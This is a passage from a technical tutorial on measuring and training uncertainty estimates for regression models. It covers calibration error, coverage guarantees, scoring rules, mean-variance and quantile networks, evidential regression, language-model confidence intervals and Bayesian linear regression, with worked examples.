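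$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j - \mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}.$$

In the coin-toss model, each bin contains easy and hard inputs in equal numbers, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ m in both. The stated values are 1 m and 3 m, which gives an ENCE of about 75%. Multiplying all stated values by a constant can't bring the ENCE to zero, because they would still differ by a factor of three while the RMSE is the same in both bins.

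ENCE is the closer counterpart of the expected calibration error in classification. If a classifier is right 75% of the time but assigns confidences of 60% and 90% at random, its calibration error is 15 percentage points. Recalibration would set both confidences to 75%, making it clear that the score doesn't distinguish between inputs. But recalibrating quantiles leaves the random differences in interval width.

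ENCE can also miss faults. A model that states $\sqrt{5}$ m for every input in the example has an ENCE of zero. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean. It is zero for this constant model and 0.5 for one that correctly states 1 m and 3 m. The coin-toss model also has a coefficient of 0.5, so the coefficient is useful only together with ENCE. ENCE also ignores the direction of the errors because it squares them. If every prediction is 2 m too far and the model states an uncertainty of 2 m, ENCE is zero. The calibration curve would show this fault, because all true values fall below the stated median.

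The objection applies more to the definition than to the correction that came with it. Levi and colleagues tested both recalibration methods on a detector that draws boxes around objects in the KITTI driving scenes. Before recalibration, ENCE for the four box coordinates was 12.6–25.4%. Scaling all standard deviations by one constant reduced it to 4.7–8.4%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 3.9–12.6%. Here the network had learned its uncertainties from data, so they already rose with the errors.

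### Coverage on average and coverage at every input

The table compares three sets of 90% intervals for the same easy and hard inputs.

| Half-width of the interval | Coverage, easy half | Coverage, hard half | Coverage overall | Average full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.85 m everywhere | nearly 100% | 80% | 90% | 7.7 m |
| 1.64 m if easy, 4.93 m if hard | 90% | 90% | 90% | 6.6 m |
| 2.62 m or 7.86 m by coin toss | nearly 100% | 80% | 90% | 10.5 m |

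All three have correct marginal coverage, which is the probability $P(Y \in C(X))$ that the interval $C(X)$ contains the true value, averaged over inputs. Only the second has correct conditional coverage, $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x)$, at each input. Its intervals are also the narrowest on average, because they are no wider than necessary on easy inputs. For a driver in fog, the constant interval misses the true value twice as often as stated. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's 95% ranges for the effect of a drug could contain the true effect for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25.

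Users want conditional coverage, but without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee it from a finite sample and still give useful intervals. Barber and colleagues restate the proof from earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Around any exact fog density, there is a range so narrow that the training set almost certainly contains no image from it. The true distance could be 1,000 m everywhere in that range, and the training data would look the same. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the data, must therefore include 1,000 m in its interval at that density at least about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to any other distance, so the expected length of the interval is infinite. A method can meet the guarantee by returning "any distance at all" in a random 90% of cases and an empty interval in the rest, regardless of the image.

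A weaker guarantee is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. Intervals with 99% marginal coverage achieve this, because they miss only 1% of cases, and even if all the misses fall into one such group, they make up at most 10% of it. But these intervals are much wider than necessary for most inputs. Barber and colleagues proved that when inputs vary continuously, no method that provides this guarantee for all possible groups can produce substantially narrower intervals.

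An engineer can guarantee coverage for a limited number of groups defined in advance, such as clear and foggy scenes, given enough held-out cases from each. If the relation between input and target also changes smoothly, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explores another compromise. In a test report, "90% coverage" normally refers to an average, so a reader should ask for the coverage in the conditions that matter, which testers can measure only if the test set includes those conditions.

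### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

A scoring rule scores each forecast against the outcome, with lower scores being better here. Averaging the scores over a test set rewards both calibration and sharpness. But the rule must not reward a model for misstating its uncertainty. For example, if the score were the squared error divided by the stated variance, a model could always improve its score by stating a larger variance.

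A proper scoring rule prevents this. If outcomes follow a distribution $P$, no forecast $Q$ has a better expected score than $P$ itself:

$$E_{y \sim P}[S(P,y)] \le E_{y \sim P}[S(Q,y)].$$

The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when $Q = P$. The negative log-likelihood is strictly proper because it adds the logarithm of the stated standard deviation to the ratio above, which penalizes overstating the uncertainty. If the true standard deviation is 2 m, the expected score, leaving out a constant, is 2.0 for a stated standard deviation of 1 m, 1.19 for 2 m and 1.51 for 4 m.

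The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the stated cumulative distribution $F$ with a step from zero to one at the true value:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz.$$

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists it as strictly proper. It has the unit of the target, and for a forecast that is a single number it equals the absolute error. For a Gaussian forecast, with $w = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, the integral is

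$$\sigma\left[w\,(2\Phi(w)-1) + 2\varphi(w) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian.

For a model that states only an interval, there is the Winkler interval score. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated coverage of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

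The first term is the width of the interval, and the others penalise a miss in proportion to its size. The expected score is lowest when the ends of the interval are the true $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) notes that the CRPS is a weighted integral of interval scores over all levels. *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (2024) also lists a one-sided version for upper bounds. The corresponding version for lower bounds would suit the braking car, for which only the lower end matters.

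The forecast of 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m has a 90% interval from 36.71 m to 43.29 m, which is 6.58 m wide. An obstacle at 35 m lies 1.71 m below this interval. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is 20 × 1.71 = 34.2 m, and adding the width gives an interval score of 40.8 m. For the CRPS, $w = -2.5$ and the three terms in the brackets are 2.47, 0.04 and −0.56. They sum to 1.94, and multiplying by the standard deviation gives a CRPS of 3.9 m. The next table adds the wider forecast, with a standard deviation of 8 m, and two other outcomes.

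| True distance | Interval score (2 m / 8 m) | CRPS (2 m / 8 m) | Negative log-likelihood (2 m / 8 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 6.6 / 26.3 | 0.5 / 1.9 | 1.6 / 3.0 |
| 35 m | 40.8 / 26.3 | 3.9 / 3.1 | 4.7 / 3.2 |
| 24 m | 261 / 83 | 14.9 / 11.6 | 33.6 / 5.0 |

All three scores rank the narrow forecast higher in the first case and the wide one higher in the others, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a confident, large error. The negative log-likelihood grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. A few extreme cases can therefore dominate an average log-likelihood, which is a problem if they are labelling errors but useful if they are missed obstacles.

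Scores can also distinguish between the three sets of intervals, which coverage could not do. The expected interval score is 8.3 for the intervals that fit each half, 10.5 for the constant intervals and 13.7 for the coin-toss intervals.

### Checking only the ranking

Some uses only require ranking predictions by uncertainty. For example, if a system passes its least certain 10% of images to a second sensor, the standard deviations it states in metres can be inaccurate as long as it selects the right images.

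Sparsification curves test this, as in the earlier comparison of scores for binned distance models. In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues (2024) define the area under the sparsification error (AUSE) as

$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \frac{1}{M(0)}\int_0^1 \left(M_U(a) - M_E(a)\right) da,$$

where $M_U(a)$ is the mean absolute error that remains after removing the share $a$ of cases with the largest stated uncertainty, $M_E(a)$ is the same after removing those with the largest actual errors (the oracle), and $M(0)$ is the error before any removal.

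Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 1, 3 and 7 m, with stated uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 m. The mean error is 3 m. Removing the most uncertain prediction leaves errors of 1, 1 and 7 m, so the mean stays at 3 m, while the oracle would remove the 7 m error and lower the mean to 1.67 m. After the second removal the curves coincide. The average gap over the four steps is 0.33 m, and dividing it by the initial mean error gives an AUSE of 0.11, a good score. Yet the stated uncertainties are far too small, since the errors are 5 to 23 times as large, and multiplying all the uncertainties by 100 would leave AUSE unchanged.

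### What happens when the measures disagree

Xiong and colleagues compared AUSE, calibration error and negative log-likelihood on four artificial datasets with known true distributions. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of five networks, whose combined forecast is a single Gaussian, and an energy-based model, which can represent distributions of any shape. They also scored the true distribution.

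Both models scored well on every measure when the noise varied with the input. When the noise was the same everywhere, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59, far from the ideal of zero, because its uncertainties were all equal and so could not be used to rank the predictions.

The measures conflicted most clearly on data with two branches, where the target was equally likely to lie on either. The ensemble predicted the midpoint, where there were hardly any data, yet its AUSE was much better than that of the true distribution (0.007 against 0.518). At the midpoint, the error is always about half the distance between the branches, so a model that learns this distance can rank its errors almost perfectly. Calibration error (0.023 against 0.0001) and negative log-likelihood (0.81 against −0.79) both correctly ranked the ensemble below the true distribution. In the earlier road-fork example,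 a model that steers at the divider would get a good AUSE if it accurately estimated its distance from either lane.

The fourth dataset had a gap in the training inputs, which the test set filled. Both models failed there, and their forecasts looked nearly identical, but AUSE was 0.60 for the ensemble and 1.39 for the energy-based model. The ensemble also had the better calibration error but the worse log-likelihood. Xiong and colleagues conclude that calibration error is the most stable and interpretable of the three measures, though the other two are also useful. They advise against Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which drifted towards zero as their test set grew. They didn't test random uncertainties, though, so their preference for calibration error doesn't answer Levi's objection.

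Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared more than ten measures of calibration on 26 datasets in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. They applied four recalibration methods to models for the 16 real datasets. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A developer could therefore make almost any method look successful by choosing the measure afterwards. They recommend the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases and about 100 per bin.

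Part of their case against proper scores is weaker than it looks. When they reduced all standard deviations of calibrated forecasts by 10%, the CRPS mostly changed by less than their 3% threshold. This is expected because every smooth proper score is flat near its optimum. For a Gaussian, a 10% understatement raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3%, but ENCE from zero to 11%. They also found that the CRPS often improved when they multiplied all predictions by 0.9, which they count against the score. But they had created the predictions by adding noise to the true values, and shrinking such predictions can make them more accurate.

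| Measure | Question it answers | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at one level | Do the 90% intervals contain 90% of the true values? | Too few in fog, too many in sunshine |
| Quantile calibration error | Are the stated probabilities right at all levels, on average? | Widths unrelated to the errors |
| ENCE | Does the stated standard deviation match the typical error? | One constant value for all inputs; errors all in one direction |
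| CRPS, interval score, log-likelihood | Which of two forecasts is better overall? | Slight overconfidence |
| AUSE | Do the most uncertain cases have the largest errors? | Uncertainties that are all ten times too small |

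## Can a network be trained to state its own uncertainty?

A network can be trained to output an uncertainty along with its prediction. This method requires the least compute, with only one pass per image, and the uncertainty can differ between fog and sunshine. But the training can worsen the prediction, the uncertainty or both, and nothing in the loss makes the uncertainty accurate in conditions missing from the training data.

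### A second output for the variance

Nix and Weigend introduced the mean-variance network in *Estimating the mean and variance of the target probability distribution* (1994). For each image $x$, the network outputs a predicted distance $\mu(x)$ and a second number $s(x)$. Since $s(x)$ can take any value, a function such as softplus, $\log(1+e^{s})$, converts it into a positive variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The engineer trains both outputs together with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. This loss compares the predicted variance with the squared error of the predicted distance, so the network can learn the variance without labels for it.

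Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. Differentiating the loss for one image with true distance $y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

Suppose the network predicts 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the obstacle is at 35 m. The gradient for the mean is 5/4 = 1.25, so training lowers the predicted distance. The gradient for the variance is (4 − 25)/32 = −0.66, so training also raises the variance. The network can therefore reduce its loss either by predicting the distance more accurately or by predicting a larger variance. Over many similar images, the variance gradient averages zero when the predicted variance equals the mean squared error. The learned variance therefore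 includes prediction error from all causes.

### Why badly fitted regions stay badly fitted

The gradient for the predicted mean is the residual (prediction minus target) divided by the predicted variance. A residual of 1 m with a standard deviation of 1 m gives a gradient of 1, while a residual of 10 m with a standard deviation of 10 m gives 10/100 = 0.1. Under squared error, the larger residual would instead produce a gradient ten times that of the smaller one.

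If the target really has a noise of 10 m, this weighting is correct, because the target carries little information about the mean. But the residual may also be large because the network hasn't yet learned to interpret foggy images, and the loss is the same in both cases. The network fits the clear scenes first, so their predicted variance shrinks and their influence on training grows, while the foggy scenes get a large variance and lose influence.

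In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error found the best fit after about 100,000 updates. One trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood still fitted poorly after ten million, and changing the optimiser, architecture or training settings didn't generally help. This second network started with roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the remaining errors, then fitted part of the curve well and the rest poorly. By the end, the loss gave the poorly fitted part so little weight that the effect was the same as sampling its points about a hundred times less often than under uniform sampling.

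Their remedy multiplies each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, which the training procedure treats as a constant. The gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 10 m and 1 m residuals in the example both produce a gradient of magnitude 1 on the mean.

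This reweighted loss solved the sine problem and also helped in a simulation where a network had to predict how an object would slide when an agent acted on it. The root mean square error fell from 0.0192 with the original loss to 0.0064 with $\beta = 0.5$, about the same as with squared error (0.0068). Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases the original loss had underweighted were the most important ones, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. A driving model that treated its hardest scenes as noise would have the same flaw.

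Reweighting the loss recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On 12 small standard datasets, squared error was the most accurate method, or statistically tied with it, every time. The same was true of the reweighted loss with $\beta = 0.5$ on seven datasets and of the original loss on five. For estimating depth in indoor photographs, reweighting reduced the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but made the predicted distributions worse, with the average log-likelihood (higher is better) falling from −4.5 to −7.5.

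### Keeping the prediction as accurate as before

A designer who already has a good distance model may not accept any loss of accuracy. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call a mean-variance network faithful if its predictions are at least as accurate as those of the same network without the variance output. They guarantee this with two changes to training. The first multiplies the gradient for the mean by the variance, which leaves $\mu - y$, as under squared error. The second stops the variance's gradient from altering the layers that the two outputs share. With the same starting values and random choices, the mean then gets exactly the same updates as it would if trained alone.

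The original loss matched the best accuracy on only one of 11 standard datasets. It did worst at predicting the resistance of yacht hulls, where its error was 0.657, compared with 0.023 for the network without a variance output. These errors are on a scale where the targets have a standard deviation of 1. The reweighted loss matched the best accuracy on seven datasets with $\beta = 0.5$ and on six with $\beta = 1$, and the faithful network matched it on all 11.

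The guarantee also means that a faithful network can never predict better than the plain one. The reweighted loss, by contrast, did slightly better than the plain network (0.272 against 0.279) in an experiment on how well RNA guides reduce gene activity. The guarantee also doesn't cover the variance. On the Boston housing data, the faithful network's average log-likelihood was −17.4, against −0.97 for a network that used a standard deviation of 1 for every house. The faithful network's calibration error was much better, though, at 0.030 against 0.168. As with the conflicting measures in the previous section, a likely explanation is that it gave a few houses far too small a variance.

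In another test, Stirn and colleagues generated about 500 points, nearly all between 2.5 and 7.5, with one isolated point on each side. The network trained with the original loss missed the isolated point at 9.5 by a wide margin and predicted a large variance to account for the error. The faithful network's prediction passed through the point. This was correct because the isolated points contained no noise, but a single observation cannot reveal that. If a training set had only one scene in dense fog, the first network would treat its distance as noise and the second would treat it as reliable. Neither network has an output that shows how little evidence one scene provides.

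### When the variance shrinks to nothing

Large networks can fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Once a prediction equals its training target, the loss is $\log \sigma$ plus a constant, where $\sigma$ is the predicted standard deviation. Each halving of $\sigma$ lowers the loss by 0.69, so the loss has no lower bound. If the network then predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm on a new image and is wrong by 1 m, the squared-error term of its loss is 5,000.

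Engineers normally limit overfitting with regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained many networks with different penalties on the mean and on the variance. With weak penalties, the predicted mean fitted the noise and the predicted variance vanished. With slightly stronger penalties on the mean, it often became nearly constant, and the predicted variance accounted for all the remaining variation. The useful range of penalties between these extremes was narrow, with some abrupt boundaries. They derived similar regions using a method from physics that replaces the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, so the problem doesn't seem specific to one architecture.

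The map can shorten the search for good settings. One setting controls how much the data count relative to the penalties, and the other controls how the penalties are divided between the mean and the variance. Trying every combination of 20 values for each would take 400 training runs. Wong-Toi and colleagues instead vary the two settings together, along one diagonal of the map, which takes 20 runs and should always cross the useful region.

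In their comparison, this search usually matched or beat the reweighted loss, sometimes by an implausible margin. On the concrete strength data, its mean squared error was 0.11, against 15 for the reweighted loss. Seitzer and Stirn both obtained sensible results with the reweighted loss on these data, so the gap probably reflects the instability of unregularized training in this set-up more than the loss itself. The search also failed on the housing data, where its error was 1.22, while always predicting the average would give about 1 on this scale.

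### Fitting the variance afterwards

A network's errors on its training data are misleadingly small, so one can fit the variance to its errors on held-out data instead. Nix and Weigend did this in 1994, as one phase of training a small network. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to large modern networks. They train the network with squared error, freeze it, and then fit the variance.

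The last layer before the output may no longer contain the information needed to estimate the variance. A network trained only to predict distance can discard anything that doesn't change its prediction, possibly including the density of the haze, even though the size of the errors depends on that density. Jordahn and colleagues therefore attach a linear variance output to each of several layers, fit each one separately on the held-out data, and average the resulting Gaussians. The Gaussians all have the frozen network's mean, so accuracy can't change.

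They tested this mainly on QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed properties. For one measure of a molecule's energy, the method's average negative log-likelihood was −3.46, against −2.98 for the best of the jointly trained networks, so the typical density at the true value was about 1.6 times as high. For a closely related energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for the method to outperform the jointly trained networks. It did worse than the reweighted loss on California house prices (0.52 against 0.43). It also worked on two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, where retraining would be impractical, but there it was compared only with a constant variance.

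Their experiments also cast doubt on the earlier diagnosis. The jointly trained networks mostly predicted well when training continued until the mean stopped improving. Their variances had shrunk to almost nothing but often still ranked the cases correctly, so Levi and colleagues' method of multiplying them by one constant fitted on held-out data made them usable. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that others stopped training when the held-out likelihood was best, which can happen before the mean is accurate. Early stopping can't explain the poor fit to the sine curve, which was still wrong after ten million updates. Badly fitted cases have little influence on the mean in any mean-variance network, but how much this harms the predictions seems to depend on the network and the data.

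### Training for quantiles instead

Quantile regression avoids the Gaussian assumption. The network outputs a few quantiles directly, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles of the distance. For a quantile at level $\tau$ and a stated value $q$, the training loss is the pinball loss:

$$\ell_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

At the 5% level, the loss increases by 0.95 for each metre the obstacle is nearer than the network's output, and by 0.05 for each metre it is farther away. Suppose the network outputs 36 m for 100 similar images, and the obstacle is nearer than that in 10 of them. Raising the output by a centimetre would add 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 cm to the total loss for those 10 images and subtract 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 cm for the other 90. The total loss would rise, so training lowers the output. The increase and decrease balance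 when five obstacles are nearer and 95 are farther away, which is the definition of the 5% quantile.

For a 90% interval, the Winkler interval score from the previous section is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the interval's two ends, so a network trained on these two quantiles minimises that score directly.

The gradient of the pinball loss depends only on whether the target lies above or below the predicted quantile. A badly fitted scene therefore influences training as much as a well-fitted one, so quantile networks avoid the trap of the mean-variance network. But separately computed quantiles can cross, so that the predicted 5% quantile lies above the 95% quantile. Extreme quantiles also need a lot of data. In 200 foggy scenes, the expected number of targets below the true 0.1% quantile is only 0.2. A network large enough to fit every training target exactly can reduce its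 training loss to zero by placing both ends of the interval on the target. Quantile networks therefore also need a check on held-out data.

### Where there were no training data

Each of these losses is a sum over training images, so two networks that agree on every training image have the same loss. They may still differ in dense fog, which the training set lacks, where one might output a standard deviation of 2 m and the other 20 m. The data provide no basis for preferring the second network, so the predicted uncertainty in fog depends on how the fitted function extrapolates.

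In a ReLU network, the raw variance output eventually changes linearly with distance from the data. The stated variance grows if this output rises, but softplus makes it shrink exponentially if the output falls. At a raw output of −5, the standard deviation is 8 cm. Regularization tends to make the functions flat instead. In Wong-Toi and colleagues' equations, the penalty has more weight where inputs are rare, so the variance there would stay close to its value for the nearest common scenes. They state that such models account only for aleatoric uncertainty. Fitting the variance on held-out data doesn't help either if those data also lack fog.

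Classifiers have a partial safeguard that regression lacks. Jordahn and colleagues consider a two-class classifier whose logit can change only slowly as the input changes. At the boundary between the classes, the probability is 50%. If the logit can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the confidence half a unit from the boundary is at most 62%. Smoothness therefore keeps the classifier uncertain between the classes, though it doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data. A mean-variance network has no such link, so its second output can stay at 2 m however gradually its mean changes.

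### Predicting a distribution over means and variances

Deep evidential regression is an attempt to obtain epistemic uncertainty from a single network. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues proposed it in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020). The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\upsilon$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weighting exponent above), which describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target:

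$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\upsilon).$$

The predicted distance is $\gamma$. The number $\upsilon$ works like a count of imaginary measurements that support this prediction, hence the term "evidence". The aleatoric variance is the expected noise, $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, and the epistemic variance is the variance of the mean, $\beta/(\upsilon(\alpha-1))$.

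The training data contain distances, not distributions over means, so the loss averages over all means and variances. This turns the prediction into a Student's t distribution (a bell shape with heavier tails than the Gaussian), which the loss scores against the true distance. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) pointed out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that a Student's t distribution has only three parameters, so different sets of four outputs can produce the same distribution. The table gives an example with $\alpha = 3$.

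| $\upsilon$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 m² | 6 m² | 8 m² |
| 1 | 8 | 4 m² | 4 m² | 8 m² |
| 3 | 12 | 6 m² | 2 m² | 8 m² |

All three rows predict exactly the same distribution for the distance, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. The data can determine the total, but not the split that the method was meant to provide.

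Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, $|y-\gamma|\,(2\upsilon+\alpha)$, to reduce the evidence where predictions are wrong. This breaks the tie, but for a reason unrelated to how much is known. The penalty shrinks with $\upsilon$, so it is lower for the first row and lower still as $\upsilon$ approaches zero. At that limit, all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The split a trained network outputs therefore depends on the penalty's weight and on when training stops. Like the rest of the loss, the penalty applies only to training images.

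*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compares evidential methods with a reference for correct epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread of predictions from an ordinary model trained repeatedly on fresh datasets of the same size. Evidential methods for classification, regression and counts did not reproduce this spread. The paper concludes that their epistemic uncertainty is relative and has no meaning as an absolute amount.

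The usual reply is that the method can still be useful as a heuristic. Amini and colleagues reported that a depth network trained on indoor scenes gave higher epistemic uncertainty for outdoor driving scenes. Meinert and colleagues accept that the method has had practical success, and also call it a heuristic rather than an exact quantification. Using it this way is reasonable in a system that sends its most uncertain images to a second sensor, provided that someone has tested the ranking on the kind of images that matter. Its usefulness as a heuristic doesn't justify entering the epistemic variance, in square metres, into a calculation of braking risk.

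### Asking a language model for an interval

Users can also ask a language model in plain words for a number and a range, without adding an output or choosing a loss function.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence intervals from language models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from school science competitions. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³. The models were small ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that are now well out of date. Their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show.

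| Stated coverage | Coverage of the intervals it wrote | Coverage of intervals from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it had access to only a random slice of its own distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval computed from it covers 0.99 × 65% ≈ 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% interval covers 59%. These figures roughly match the table, but a model that gave the same interval at every requested level would also roughly match it.

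The last column comes from a different method, which uses the softmax that a language model computes over possible next tokens (pieces of text). The method reads off the probability of each whole number as the answer and builds an interval from those probabilities. This is the binned regression described earlier, with powers of ten as bins. Coverage improved at every level. The interval score, a measure of overall quality, improved from 238 to 191 at the 99% level but worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level.

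Newer models do better, though they remain overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The models could search a collection of older news articles. None reached the requested 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

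The intervals were somewhat informative, since all the models tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were worse. But coverage depended strongly on the size of the true value. It was above 80% for most models when the value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when the value exceeded 100,000. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models did better and that more reasoning before answering didn't always help. More reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at a medium setting.

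Models can give intervals that are too narrow even when they can calculate them from data. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, artificial datasets and tools for writing and running code. Among other tasks, the models had to estimate the average effect of a treatment with a 95% interval. These are confidence intervals, since the effect is a fixed quantity, but one can count their coverage in the same way. Coverage fell short of 95% on both the realistic and the harder tasks. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the realistic tasks but only fourth on the harder ones, mainly because of its intervals.

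A model's internal state may contain information about uncertainty that its written answer leaves out. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* read a variance from the inner layers of a regression network. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained a small additional model to predict, from a language model's internal activity, how widely the language model's numerical answers would vary if it answered many times. The predicted intervals contained close to the intended share of those answers. The intervals show how consistent a model's answers are, but a model can give nearly the same wrong number every time.

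Held-out questions with known answers can also be used to correct the interval widths. Epstein and colleagues moved both ends of every interval outwards by the same constant, which brought coverage close to 99% and more than halved the average interval score at that level. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* instead multiplies each stated width by the same factor, so intervals for large quantities expand more. How well either correction works depends on how closely the held-out questions resemble the ones users ask later.

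## How do Bayesian methods obtain uncertainty for a continuous output?

Ordinary training picks one of the many functions that fit the training data about equally well. Bayesian methods keep all of them, weight each by how plausible it is given the data, and average their predictions, so the combined prediction covers a wider range of values where plausible functions disagree. This average has an exact formula for simple models, but neural networks need approximations, which tend to lose the disagreement where it matters most.

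### From prior to prediction

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the model's parameters that the engineer chooses before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the training data $D$ if the parameters were $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

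The denominator doesn't depend on $\theta$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the target $y$ at a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The variance of this predictive distribution is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, as stated earlier, and the derivation is short. Write $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma^2_\theta$ for the mean and variance that parameters $\theta$ predict at $x$. For fixed $\theta$, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma^2_\theta + \mu_\theta^2$. Averaging this over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

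$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = E[\sigma^2_\theta] + E[\mu_\theta^2] - (E[\mu_\theta])^2 = E[\sigma^2_\theta] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_\theta).$$

By the law of total variance, the total predictive variance equals the average predicted noise variance plus the variance of the predicted means. This identity holds for any distribution over $\theta$, even a badly wrong one, so it can't be used to check the posterior.

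### A straight line worked in full

Suppose an engineer wants to convert the reading $x$ of a range sensor into a distance $y$ in metres. The engineer assumes that $y = \theta x$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and gives the slope $\theta$ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In nine bench tests, the sensor reads 1 each time and the measured distances average 1 m. The sum of the squared inputs and the sum of the input-target products are therefore both 9.

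Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

$$-\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - \theta x_i)^2 = -5\theta^2 + 9\theta + \text{const} = -\frac{10}{2}(\theta - 0.9)^2 + \text{const}.$$

This describes a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and variance 0.1. The data alone would give a slope of 1, and the prior pulls it slightly towards zero. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the same formulas for any number of parameters.

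By the law of total variance, the predictive variance is $1 + 0.1x^2$. At a reading of 1 it is 1.1, nearly all of it noise. At a reading of 10 it is 11, and 10 of that comes from uncertainty about the slope. The 95% interval there is 9 ± 6.5 m. So far the interval behaves as one would want, widening where nobody has tested the sensor.

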